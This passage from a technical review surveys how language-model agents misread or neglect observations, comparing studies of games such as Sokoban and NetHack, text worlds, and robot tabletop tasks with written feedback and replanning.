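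The small models also made mistakes as actors. Qwen3-VL-8B filled in only 54% to 66% of its own forms correctly in that role, even though the right answers were in the prompt, so the screenshot and the describer can't account for all of its errors.

### Asking the models to look again

Li and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When the forms differ, a program pauses the game and shows both models the disputed entries without marking which are correct. The models then discuss the scene for up to three rounds.

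In one recorded Sokoban example, the planner correctly identified a box directly above the player and instructed the actor to go around it. The actor mistook the square above for empty floor, moved up and pushed the box against a wall. With the remedy, the program reported that the two models disagreed about the squares above and to the right. The actor then rechecked, identified the box and went left instead.

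For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the remedy raised success in Sokoban from 75.1% to 86.6%. Drawing new responses from both models until their forms agreed gave 74.9%, so extra attempts alone didn't help. The discussion added no new information about the board, so the models could often get the right fact from a picture they had first misread. A single wrong reading is therefore weak evidence that a model can't see something.

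The discussion resolved 98.0% of the disagreements in these Sokoban runs. In some of these cases the models may have agreed on a wrong reading, because one model's confident mistake can lead the other to abandon a correct reading.

### True text that an agent ignores

An agent can hold a false belief even when there is no picture to misread. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied this in ALFWorld, where all observations are text. In their example, the agent reads that there is a knife on the table but reasons that it still needs to find one and goes off to search.

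They collected 100 cases of this kind from trained agents and measured what the agents believed by adding a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key was in the box. The measure compares the model's raw scores for the two answers, and subtracts the preference that the question produces with no history:

belief = (score of yes − score of no, with history) − (score of yes − score of no, without history)

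The researchers reversed the sign when the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief. Before the action, the values were near zero. After acting but before seeing the result, the agent held a strong, false belief about what had happened. Reading the true result changed the value only slightly, and it remained negative.

Adding a description of the true state corrected the agents' beliefs and markedly raised success. The relevant observation was already in the prompt, but the agents had kept to what they expected. Adding true facts can therefore fix a failure to take in text as well as a failure to see, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that perception was the problem.

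These cases show that such neglect happens, but Wang, Leong and colleagues chose them because the agent had ignored something, so the cases can't show how much it matters overall. Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to predict each result, compare it with the observation and update its beliefs raised average success by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points over a standard agent that reasons before acting. Either that model lost few games because of the neglect, or the prompt did little to reduce it.

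### Models that answer from their own descriptions

The comparisons of words and pictures in games did not show what happens when a model has to write the description itself. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about images. In one condition, the model answered from the image. In the other, it first wrote an exhaustive description without knowing the question, then answered from that description alone.

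Using the description lowered the average scores of the four open models tested by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points across 17 benchmarks. Because the loss was so small, Yang and colleagues treat a model's description as a fair record of what it saw. The result also fits the idea that text from a simulator helps mainly because it is accurate, since putting a model's own perception into words brought no average gain.

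They then used the descriptions to trace wrong answers to their causes, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger models:

- **Better perception.** A stronger model describes the image, and the original model answers again with that description.
- **Better reasoning.** The original model describes the image, and a stronger model answers from that description. This counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image.

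In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B read the short-run equilibrium on an economic graph as an output of 500. With GPT-5.6 Luna's description of the graph, it gave the correct answer of 400.

Whether description or reasoning was the main weakness depended on both the model and the test. On the general benchmark MME, better descriptions fixed 79% of Gemma-3-27B's errors, and better reasoning fixed 51%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 55% and 70%. On MathVista, usually considered a reasoning test, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning for all four models, though neither fixed more than a quarter of any model's errors.

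The two shares overlap. On average, about 40% of the errors that at least one change repaired could be repaired by either change alone. A strong reasoner can sometimes work around a vague description, and a clear description can make the reasoning easier. The test is also somewhat biased towards attributing errors to perception, because the original model gets up to four chances with better descriptions, while the stronger models get two with the original descriptions. Four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time.

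These results all come from single questions, 200 per benchmark. A game requires a new description at every step, so a loss of a point or two can add up over a long run. A description written without a question in mind may also work better for a test about one image than for a game in which the important detail changes every turn.

### When seeing and solving both work

Some errors don't fit either category. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same question in three ways: extracting the needed facts from the image, solving the question from the correct facts, and answering directly from the image. If the question asked for the sum of two bars in a chart, the model would read the two values in the first test, add two given values in the second, and do both in the third.

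In separate tests, InternVL3.5-8B extracted the facts correctly for 90.3% of the chart questions and solved 97.6%, but it answered only 66.6% correctly when asked directly. It passed both separate tests on 75.6% of the questions it got wrong when asked directly. Across the models and datasets, this share ranged from 17.7% to 75.6%. A model can therefore pass a perception test and still fail to use what it sees. For example, the Pac-Man agent in *Where It Breaks* (2026) transcribed all 24 test screenshots exactly, but that alone doesn't show that it would play well from them.

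Writing the facts down appears to help much more here than in the study by Yang and colleagues, which found small differences. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues prompted their models to reason in writing before answering, which lets a model note what it sees in both conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues also gave their models the question when the models extracted the facts, and the models only had to find a few exact values.

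Their method can still overcount perception failures, because it labels a wrong answer as an extraction failure whenever the extracted facts contain a mistake, even if the model couldn't have answered correctly from accurate facts. Exact extraction also isn't always necessary, since someone who miscounts five cubes as six can still be right that there are more cubes than balls. In scenes of simple shapes, Molmo2 extracted both required counts correctly for only 20.9% of the questions but answered 32.4% correctly when asked directly.

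### Finishing a task without knowing the world

Another approach asks what an agent knows after it has played. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, built 30 text worlds with between three and 20 rooms. Agents first carried out tasks there, such as fetching a key from the canteen. They then took a quiz, called Task2Quiz, about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and whether objects were locked or open. These are the results for agents that kept their full history:

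| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks had the best quiz score, but not necessarily the most information about its surroundings. If an agent had never visited the room or tried the lock in question, the correct answer was "non-answerable". An agent that explored little could therefore earn points by giving that answer. Liu and colleagues found that models often earned points this way on questions about directions and connections.

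The two scores also naturally differ because most tasks require knowledge of only part of the world. An agent can fetch the key without knowing where the bedroom is. As the worlds grew, GLM-4.6 went from completing every task to failing many of them, while its quiz score changed little. Longer routes give an agent more chances to choose badly, even when its knowledge of the world stays about the same.

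Replacing the full history with a memory system called Mem0 produced a similar gap between task and quiz results. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 43.3% of its tasks, a drop of 20.5 points, but its quiz score fell by less than two points. The quiz may have missed the details that mattered for the next move. It also came after the tasks, so unlike the forms in the planner-actor study, it can't show what an agent believed when it made a particular mistake.

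Task2Quiz doesn't test vision, because its worlds are entirely text. A wrong answer can mean that the agent forgot something, inferred it badly or gave up too soon on a question it could have answered. *Theory of Space* (2026) includes rendered rooms as well as text ones and asks models for a map of what they believe as they explore. The models were fairly capable with text but severely limited with images. But a wrong map doesn't always mean that a model misread a picture, because the models were also poor at deciding where to look.

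## NetHack results from 2024 to 2026

The tests that separate misreading from bad choices use short tasks in which failure has few consequences. A full game of NetHack can take tens of thousands of steps, and a single death ends it. The player also starts each level with an almost empty map and has to fill it in by exploring.

After carrying the amulet back to the surface, the player still has to cross several extra levels called the Elemental Planes and offer it at the right altar to finish the game. Players call this ascending. The way down also branches. The Gnomish Mines, for example, lead several levels deeper and then stop, so an agent that takes them has to come back up.

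Some important facts in NetHack are missing from both the screen and any description of the current scene. Prayer can save a dying character, but praying again too soon is dangerous, and the game doesn't show how long is left to wait. Characters can eat fresh corpses, but an old one can kill them, and a corpse's name doesn't give its age, so the player has to remember when the monster died.

### A score built from human games

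Almost every agent loses, so counting wins would give nearly all of them the same score of zero. NetHack's own points are a poor substitute, because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Paglieri and colleagues therefore built BALROG's progress score from a dataset of games that people had played. For each dungeon level, they worked out how many of the players who reached it went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which measures how strong the character has become. An episode's score is the higher of the two figures:

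progress = max(P(win | d), P(win | x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached and x is its highest experience level. The starting levels count as 0% and a win counts as 100%. As an invented example, suppose 6% of the people who reached dungeon level 10 went on to win, and 9% of those who reached experience level 8 did. An agent that reached both would score 9%, the higher of the two.

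That 9% can overstate the agent's own chance of winning. People who reach dungeon level 10 usually have a well-equipped character, but an agent can hurry down the stairs without one, earn the same credit and die on arrival. It can also gain depth in the Gnomish Mines, which don't lead to the amulet. High scores are therefore harder to interpret than low ones, since an agent at 1% or 2% has hardly got past the opening levels.

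### The first agents

In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) introduced NetPlay, the first language-model agent to play NetHack zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. They chose the game because most earlier agents of this kind had played Minecraft, where long-term planning is fairly straightforward, or had controlled robots in simple settings with few objects. NetPlay chose from skills written in code. They did not systematically compare it with an agent limited to primitive actions, so the study can't show how much the skills contributed.

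BALROG's agents could take only primitive actions. They read the language wrapper's sentences and a character map, and each model played five games. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 1.57% progress (standard error 0.40 points). GPT-4o averaged 0.37%, and several models scored zero. The best single episode, played by Gemini 1.5 Pro with an image added to its input, ended at dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

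Paglieri and colleagues saw agents get cornered in fights and fail to plan ahead. They attribute o1-preview's higher score to the long reasoning it writes before each answer. That explanation is plausible, but five games per model are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

### Knowing the danger and walking into it

Some of the deaths looked avoidable, because the models seemed to know that the actions leading to them were mistakes. Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about typical beginners' mistakes and compared the answers with the models' play. They call the mismatch between the answers and the play a "knowing-doing gap".

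The most widespread mismatch between the models' conclusions and their actions involved rotten food. All seven models concluded, at least in part, that eating it was a bad idea, but five ate it anyway. GPT-4o often died from eating it.

The evidence about leaving the dungeon is more mixed. Climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game at once, and six of the seven models did so. Of these six, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had recognised this as a mistake when asked. The other four had reached the wrong conclusion, so they may not have known the rule.

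Even some of the deaths from rotten food could be perception errors rather than decision errors. A model may have learned that old corpses are dangerous but be unable to tell that a particular corpse is old. The description doesn't give the corpse's age, and BALROG's harness keeps only 16 observations, so the one showing the monster's death may have dropped out of the prompt.

The stairs are different because the description includes both the staircase and the dungeon level number. An actor that knows the rule and still climbs them has made a decision error. Overeating is also clearly a decision error, since models died from it even when their prompt advised against it.

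A direct question also draws attention to a danger. Asking what happens if you climb the stairs on level 1 suggests a catch, whereas during play the staircase is one item in a long description. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in Sokoban, where it almost never noticed that a sub-goal was blocked until extra facts pointed to the problem.

### The same text with three sets of actions

The most careful comparison of action sets dates from September 2026, when Cupiał and colleagues had each of 14 models play NetHack with primitive actions only, with 78 skills only, and with both. Only the list of actions and their explanations changed between conditions, while the description format, prompt template and supporting software stayed the same. The actor received its two latest observations and five turns of history.

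Every model played 64 episodes with each set of actions, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the cost. The table gives averages across the 14 models.

| | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per episode | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost per episode | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

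All 14 models made more progress with skills than with primitive actions. Agents reached the second dungeon level in 72% of episodes with skills and 13% with primitive actions. GPT-5 had the highest average progress, at 4.64% with skills and 1.78% with primitive actions. It reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of episodes with skills, but in only one of 32 (3%) with primitive actions. With skills, it reached level 8 in a quarter of its episodes.

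The choice of actions could matter more than the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, averaged 2.24% progress with skills, at about ten cents an episode. GPT-5 made less progress with primitive actions and cost about $50 an episode.

Skills cut the average cost by 86%, mainly because the models made about a fifth as many calls. GPT-5 accounted for more than four fifths of the total cost with primitive actions, but the reduction was still about 83% without it.

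Primitive actions are hard partly because a single NetHack command can take several keystrokes. To throw a javelin, the actor has to choose "throw", then the javelin's inventory letter, then a direction. Even an actor that understands the scene can lose track of the sequence before it chooses the direction. The skill "fight_ranged" handles the whole sequence in one choice.

Cupiał and colleagues tested GPT-5 on seven small MiniHack tasks, and skills raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average. GPT-5 succeeded almost every time on three tasks that required finding the stairs through rooms and corridors. On a task that required finding a wand and using it to kill a minotaur, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%. The hardest task combined a maze, a lava crossing and a fight, and GPT-5 solved 25% of its episodes with skills and none without.

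### When the skills run out

No fixed set of skills covers everything in NetHack. In one episode where GPT-5 could use both skills and primitive actions, a guard found the character in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for that. GPT-5 opened and cancelled unrelated menus, called "explore" to no effect and walked back and forth. It then used primitive actions to drop all 650 gold pieces and follow the corridor out, and went back to exploring with skills.

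Cupiał and colleagues tested this kind of fallback by having Gemma 4 31B play with one family of skills removed at a time. Removing the exploration skills, which include taking the stairs, hurt performance most. Performance generally dropped less when the model also had primitive actions.

On average, however, agents with both kinds of action did slightly worse than agents with skills alone and cost more than twice as much. Some models did better with both, such as Qwen 3.5 27B, which rose from 3.41% to 3.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.89% to 0.13%. A model with both kinds has to decide how much detail to control as well as what to do, and a weak model may do that badly.

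These agents were still far from winning. Cupiał and colleagues list rare game knowledge, careful tactics and long-term management of supplies among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

### A searchable record of the whole game

The agents in that study had little memory because their prompt held only a few recent turns. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness instead adds every action and the resulting observation to a log file. The actor is a coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs.

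The log grows far too long to fit in a prompt, so the agent searches it with text commands or short Python programs. For instance, it could find the turn when it last prayed or the place where it saw a staircase two levels up. The harness never summarises the log, so a detail that seemed useless is still there if it matters later.

For NetHack, the agent receives BALROG's usual text observations and uses BALROG's actions, but it can send up to 30 actions at once. The harness interrupts a batch if the character takes damage or changes level, a new monster appears, or a single action takes several turns. An episode can last up to 20,000 actions, four times the limit that Cupiał and colleagues set.

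Fox and colleagues compared this agent with the same coding agent without a log. The agent without a log saw the current observation in its prompt and could write its own notes. Both played "lifetimes" of five episodes in a row, and the log carried over from one episode to the next. Except in the last column, the figures below are the best scores from each lifetime, averaged over all lifetimes.

| Model | Lifetimes with each agent | Without the log | With the log | Highest single score with the log |
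|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 13.5% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 5.1% | 11.3% | 37.9% |

The log roughly doubled the average for both models. The record of 40.8% is much less typical than these averages because it is the best of 50 episodes. The averages also overstate typical performance, because they count only the best episode in each lifetime. For GPT-5.6, those best episodes averaged 24.5%, so its average over all episodes must lie between 4.9%, if the other four episodes in each lifetime scored zero, and 24.5%.

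In the first episode of a lifetime, before any earlier game was on record, all the agents scored poorly and the log gave only a modest advantage. The best of ten first episodes reached 25.7%. Most of the log's benefit came in later episodes. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two episodes below 5% and then reached 20% to 40%, while most lifetimes without the log continued to score low.

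This pattern suggests that the log helped mainly by carrying lessons from a dead character to the next one. But all five episodes of a lifetime used the same seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon, so part of the gain may come from remembering that dungeon. Using a new seed for each episode would show how much of the learning was about NetHack in general.

The comparison with and without the log is also flawed because the two agents' prompts differed in other ways. At every turn, the prompt for the agent with the log suggested using programs to read coordinates, keep track of explored routes and solve spatial puzzles. The agent without the log had the same tools, but its prompt only told it to inspect the game and submit its next actions. The log may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

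Both agents received a page of advice about the game, including never to take the up staircase on level 1 and to eat only corpses that are fresh or known to be safe. These two rules address the mistakes that killed BALROG's agents in 2024, so any comparison with those agents' scores includes the effect of the advice.

### The same log on number-free grids

Fox and colleagues also tested the log in ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without stated rules, using text grids with one character for each of the 4,096 squares. The log raised average scores by 18.0 percentage points across three models. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4%, counting the better of two attempts at each game.

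A further experiment on these games bears more directly on how agents use text. Fox and colleagues kept the log and GPT-5.5 the same and changed only the tools:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Every version had access to the same text. The largest gain came with Python, which lets an agent calculate shapes and positions instead of reading thousands of characters. The weaker versions therefore made less use of the text.

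Memory has also made a large difference to newer models in these games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

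### From Glyphbox to a win

Hobbyists have been working on the same problem. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes starting the year convinced that a model could win only with a carefully handmade harness. That harness, Glyphbox, gave the agent functions for finding paths and exploring automatically, limited how much old text stayed in the prompt, and had the agent keep explicit notes. Fox and colleagues report that the best of its 37 episodes with GPT-5.2 scored 12.56%.

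In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-episode score on BALROG's leaderboard, 20.61%, from the best of its five attempts. Agents on this leaderboard get the last 16 observations and no extra tools.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, then won the game. It ascended on a public NetHack server on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Kenny knows of no earlier recorded win by a language-model agent. To have even odds of surviving that many turns, a player must average no more than about one fatal mistake per 54,000 turns.

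GPT-6 Astra built its own harness for this run, so Kenny wrote none of the code. It played through a terminal and received the screen as text with some added structure. It could send several keystrokes at a time, and it wrote helper programs for the tedious parts. It kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation. It could also consult NetHack's source code, as many human players do.

One win in three attempts is too little to tell how often this agent would succeed. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by bots and AI models so far as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. GPT-6 Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter. But the character alone can't explain its success, since the agents of Cupiał and colleagues also played Valkyries.

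The three work for Antithesis, a software-testing company whose own system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The system searches through possible games and succeeds if it finds one winning path, no matter how many others end in death. This is a different task from playing one game to the end on a public server, where an agent can't undo its moves.

### How much the description limited these scores

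The results of agents that read similar text have ranged from scoring zero to winning the game, which suggests that the text was not the main obstacle. This needs a closer look because the actions, memory and model often change together from one row of the table to the next.

| Agent | What it read | Actions | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, BALROG | wrapper sentences and map | primitive | 16 observations | 1.57% on average |
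| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG | wrapper sentences and map | primitive | 16 observations | 20.61%, best of 5 |
| GPT-5, Cupiał and colleagues | wrapper sentences and map | primitive | five turns | 1.78% on average |
| GPT-5, Cupiał and colleagues | wrapper sentences and map | skills | five turns | 4.64% on average |
| GPT-5.6, Fox and colleagues | BALROG's text | primitive, in batches | own notes | 13.5%, average best of 5 |
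| GPT-5.6, Fox and colleagues | BALROG's text | primitive, in batches | full log | 24.5%, average best of 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Kenny | terminal screen | keys in batches, own programs | files | won, third attempt |

Information missing from the text limits how well any agent can do, however capable it is. If a second agent does better with the same text, actions and memory, the first must have been performing below that limit. The two BALROG rows come closest to such a test. Scores can't be negative, so GPT-6 Astra's best episode is enough to show that its five episodes averaged at least 4.1%, more than twice o1-preview's average. The runs are about two years apart, and BALROG's software may have changed between them, but the comparison strongly suggests that the 2024 models could have done better with the text they had.

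The skills comparison is better controlled, but it is weaker evidence about the text descriptions than it first appears. A skill works from the game's exact data, including a stored map of the rooms, doors and traps the player has seen, rather than from the description. An actor that calls the "goto_room" skill therefore never has to work out where "near east southeast" is. Skills may help because they save the model thousands of small choices or because they get around a vague description, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

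The log doesn't settle the question either, since it gives the agent more text than the current description contains. Agents benefit from it, which shows that they need facts from the past, such as how their previous character died, and that their own notes don't preserve enough of them. A better description of the present scene would not include those facts.

GPT-6 Astra's win is the least controlled result, because almost everything about the setup was new. It still shows that an agent can win NetHack from text alone, at least when that text is the game's own screen and the agent can keep notes and look up the rules.

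Researchers could measure the effect of the wrapper's wording directly by keeping the same strong model, primitive actions and kind of memory, and changing only the text. For example, they could replace "near east southeast" with exact coordinates, or remove the map. Nottingham and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in single MiniHack rooms, with models from 2023. The full-game comparisons here don't vary the text in this way, so they show that other things limited the agents, but not how much a better description would help.

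## Trials of arranging and handling objects on a table

A robot at a real table has no internal game state to read, so its description of the scene can be false as well as incomplete. A cup can stand anywhere and at any angle, and a grasp can fail because the gripper is two centimetres off. A well-chosen action can also fail because a block slips or rolls away. These problems were milder for the table robot of Nottingham and colleagues, which had to distinguish only ten cells.

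### From the camera to the plan and back

Robots that follow a language model's plan typically use a chain of programs, and each link can add its own kind of error:

| Link | What it produces | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | names and outlines of objects in the image | a missed object or a wrong name |
| Position estimate | a point in the robot's coordinates | an offset of some centimetres |
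| Sentences | a list of objects or relations | a hidden object left out, a guess stated as fact |
| Planner (the actor) | a sequence of skills | a step that uses something not in the scene |
| Motion | movements of the arm | a missed grasp, a drop, a collision |
| Success check | "success" or "failure" | the wrong verdict |

Detectors differ in how many objects they miss and how many they report falsely. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) compared two detectors on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD found 72.0% of the objects, and 85.7% of its reports were correct. MDETR found 87.5% of the objects, but only 39.6% of its reports were correct, so a planner would have received about three false objects for every two real ones. A detector is also more likely to miss something when a task needs several objects. If a task needs four and the detector finds each one 72% of the time, independently,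 it will list all four in only 27% of scenes.

A detector can name an object wrongly without causing any visible failure later in the task. In *Multi-modal Interactive Control of Robotic Arm based on Offline Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated robot sorted coloured blocks into bowls using a detector's written list. The detector confused pink and yellow, but the recorded completion rate was still 100%.

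Errors in locating objects depend partly on how accurately the robot's camera is calibrated. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) calibrated their camera's position to within a centimetre and its angle to within one to two degrees. For an object a metre away, that angular error can shift the estimated position by 1.7 to 3.5 cm, enough for the robot to miss a small block.

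Text descriptions of a scene usually omit how sure the detector was. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a book on a shelf. In the first camera image, the book seemed to be in the gripper, so a vision-language model recorded that the robot was holding it. The resulting plan, to drive to the shelf and put the book down, failed because the gripper was empty. A second system allowed for both possibilities. It planned to try placing the book, then go to the book, grasp it and place it, which works either way but takes some extra steps.

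The planner can also add false details to a correct description. *HEAL* (2025) tested language models on written household scenes that listed the possible states of each object. A chair could be clean, free, grabbed or occupied, but one model set a goal for the chair to be "arranged".

The planner can detect a failed movement only through the success check. For stacked blocks, Huang and colleagues counted a placement as successful if the block's measured centre was within 3 cm of the intended spot. The blocks were 4 cm wide, so a block that fell and came to rest flat against the tower would be 4 cm away. A measurement error of just over 1 cm could therefore make the check report this failure as a success.

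A false alarm causes an unnecessary retry, but a missed failure leaves the planner working from an incorrect description of the scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step works 80% of the time and a failed step leaves everything in place. A ten-step task then succeeds in 11% of runs. With a perfect check and one retry per step, the success rate rises to 66%. If the check misses half of the failures, the rate is 28%.

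### Telling the planner what happened

Earlier language-model planners for robots generally assumed that every step they proposed would work. Huang and colleagues at Google added written feedback to the planner's prompt as the robot worked. In the tabletop trials, this feedback covered the names of the objects present, whether the last action had succeeded, and which parts of the goal the robot had achieved so far.

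In their simulated test, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions such as "put the blocks in their matching bowls". The planner was a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers ran each of the eight tasks for 50 episodes of up to 15 steps and added random noise to the camera image and the arm's movements. The table shows four of the tasks and the average of all eight.

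| Task | Object names at the start | Names and success reports | Names and achieved goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Average of eight tasks | 38% | 43% | 51% |

Success reports alone raised the average by only five points. A list of achieved goals helped more, perhaps because a report on the last action doesn't show whether the arm has since knocked over part of a tower. But the planner in the last column also wrote out its reasoning before each step, so part of the gain may have come from that reasoning.

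All of this feedback came from the simulator's record, so the planner's text contained no errors from misread images. The robot still failed to stack the blocks in at least 74% of episodes. The planner may have chosen poor actions, or the pick-and-place skill may have missed, since it located the blocks in a noisy camera image and its movements were also noisy.

The second test used a real arm with a camera on its wrist, and MDETR supplied the object names. In one task, the robot had to complete a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked, and in the other it had to sort fruit from bottles. The researchers again disturbed the arm on purpose. Each single-task figure comes from only ten runs.

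| Feedback | Finish the stack | Sort fruit from bottles | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names once, at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Updated object names | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success reports | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The two kinds of feedback fix different problems. Without updated object names, the planner left out objects that had been hidden at the start, such as the bottom block of the small tower. It also didn't retry failed grasps unless it received success reports. Many runs contained both problems, which would explain why neither kind of feedback helped much alone.

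Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate for each task. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten could plausibly have a true success rate from 44% to 97%. The overall difference is much more certain, with 18 successes in 20 runs with both kinds of feedback and four in 20 without updates.

The benefit of a success check also depends on how often the arm fails, so a robot that rarely missed would gain less from one. The researchers controlled the failure rate, but their main text gives the typical disturbance as 4 mm, while the appendix gives 15 mm for stacking and 7 mm for sorting.

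Huang and colleagues also saw the planner ignore correct feedback and propose actions with objects that were not in the scene. The ALFWorld agents failed in a similar way when they read that a knife was on the table and then went off to look for one.

### Explaining a failed step from a picture

The success reports in *Inner Monologue* told the planner that a step had failed but not why. Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025), in *LERa*, used a vision-language model to write the explanation. LERa stands for "look, explain, replan", and it starts only after a separate check has detected a failure:

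1. **Look.** The model receives the camera image and the failed action. It describes the scene and suggests what went wrong.
2. **Explain.** It reads this description with the instruction and the current plan, and writes how to correct the plan.
3. **Replan.** It turns the correction into a list of actions that the robot can carry out.

The model therefore tailors its description of the scene to a particular failure, much as BLINDER selected facts for a particular task. The last two steps don't use the image, so any mistake in the description carries over into the new plan.

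The simulated table test had ten tasks with ten runs each, and plans of between four and 16 actions. The arm could drop a block during any pick or place. To isolate recovery from other problems, the researchers supplied a correct initial plan and a perfect failure check. They also tested versions of LERa with steps removed:

| After a failed step | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the old plan | 19% | 19% |
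| Replan, no image | 53% | 56% |
| Explain and replan, no image | 75% | 72% |
| Replan directly from the image | 67% | 82% |
| Look and replan | 79% | 87% |
| Look, explain and replan (LERa) | 67% | 86% |

Replanning of any kind helped a great deal, but including the image did not always improve results further. GPT-4o did slightly better without the image than with the full method, although a gap of eight runs in 100 could be chance. A failure in this simulator usually meant a dropped block, and the fix was to find the block and pick it up again. The model could infer that from the name of the failed action.

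An image matters more when a failure could have several causes. In a set of 524 simulated household tasks, half of the scenes contained a changed object, such as a microwave that was already open. Without an image, GPT-4o succeeded in 50% of the tasks, no better than with no replanning, and with LERa it succeeded in 94%.

Some of the remaining failures in the tabletop trials were planning errors. The model told the robot to pick up a block without first locating it, or to move blocks that were already in the right place. Smaller models made the second mistake more often.

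A real robot also needs a failure check that works. Pchelintsev and colleagues tested imperfect checks only in household simulations, with an older model, MiniGPT-v2. In one set of rooms, the success rate with replanning fell from 45% to 22% when the check's error rate rose from about 2.5% to 15%.

LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials with a real robot arm that moved objects from a table into a container. The trials included no comparison without replanning. In one trial, the instruction was to remove the apple and the lemon, but the detector had labelled a green pear as an apple. The gripper failed to lift the pear, and LERa at first just repeated the attempt. The pear then happened to turn slightly, and from the new view the model recognised that it was not an apple and removed that step from the plan. If the first grasp had worked, the robot might well have put the pear in the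 container.

### Why perception matters more for a robot arm

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes of failure in two kinds of simulated task. In the household tasks, the model chose skills such as "find an apple" or "pick up the apple". In the manipulation tasks, it controlled an arm with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for opening or closing it. The researchers classified the errors in 110 failed episodes by GPT-4o, ten from each of 11 groups of tasks.

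| | Perception | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Household | 4% | 41% | 55% |

The difference comes from the information each task requires. The command "pick up the apple" requires only the information that there is an apple, because the simulator handles the grasp. Choosing the seven numbers requires the apple's position and orientation, and an error too small to change any sentence about the scene can still make the gripper miss the apple.

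Removing the image from the input gave similar results. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 28.9% to 16.2% on 228 manipulation tasks but hardly changed on 300 household tasks (56.3% with images and 58.0% without). It could still complete some manipulation tasks without the image because the prompt included estimated object positions as text.

The images in the manipulation tasks also had numbered boxes drawn around the objects. Without these boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on the 48 basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, or six fewer tasks. Even with the boxes, the most common perception error was misidentifying an object or its properties, which accounted for 22% of all manipulation errors.

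The 33% is probably too low an estimate of how much misperception mattered. Yang and colleagues counted inaccurate gripper positions as planning errors, but a model may choose a wrong position because it has misjudged where the object is. They also didn't rerun the failed episodes with correct facts, so the breakdown depends on how they interpreted each failure.

### Rejecting objects and movements that don't fit

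Several recent systems check a plan before the robot moves. The simplest check compares the names in the plan with the detector's list. In the system of Hong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 receives a short text with the name and type of each detected object, but not the image. It must output a structured command, such as a request to pour into a particular cup. A program rejects the command if a required field is missing, a number is outside its allowed range, or the named cup isn't on the list. If the instruction could refer to either of two cups, the model prompts the user to choose one.

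This check catches a command that names a cup that doesn't exist, but it misses one that names the wrong real cup, as can happen when the detector swaps the labels of two similar cups.

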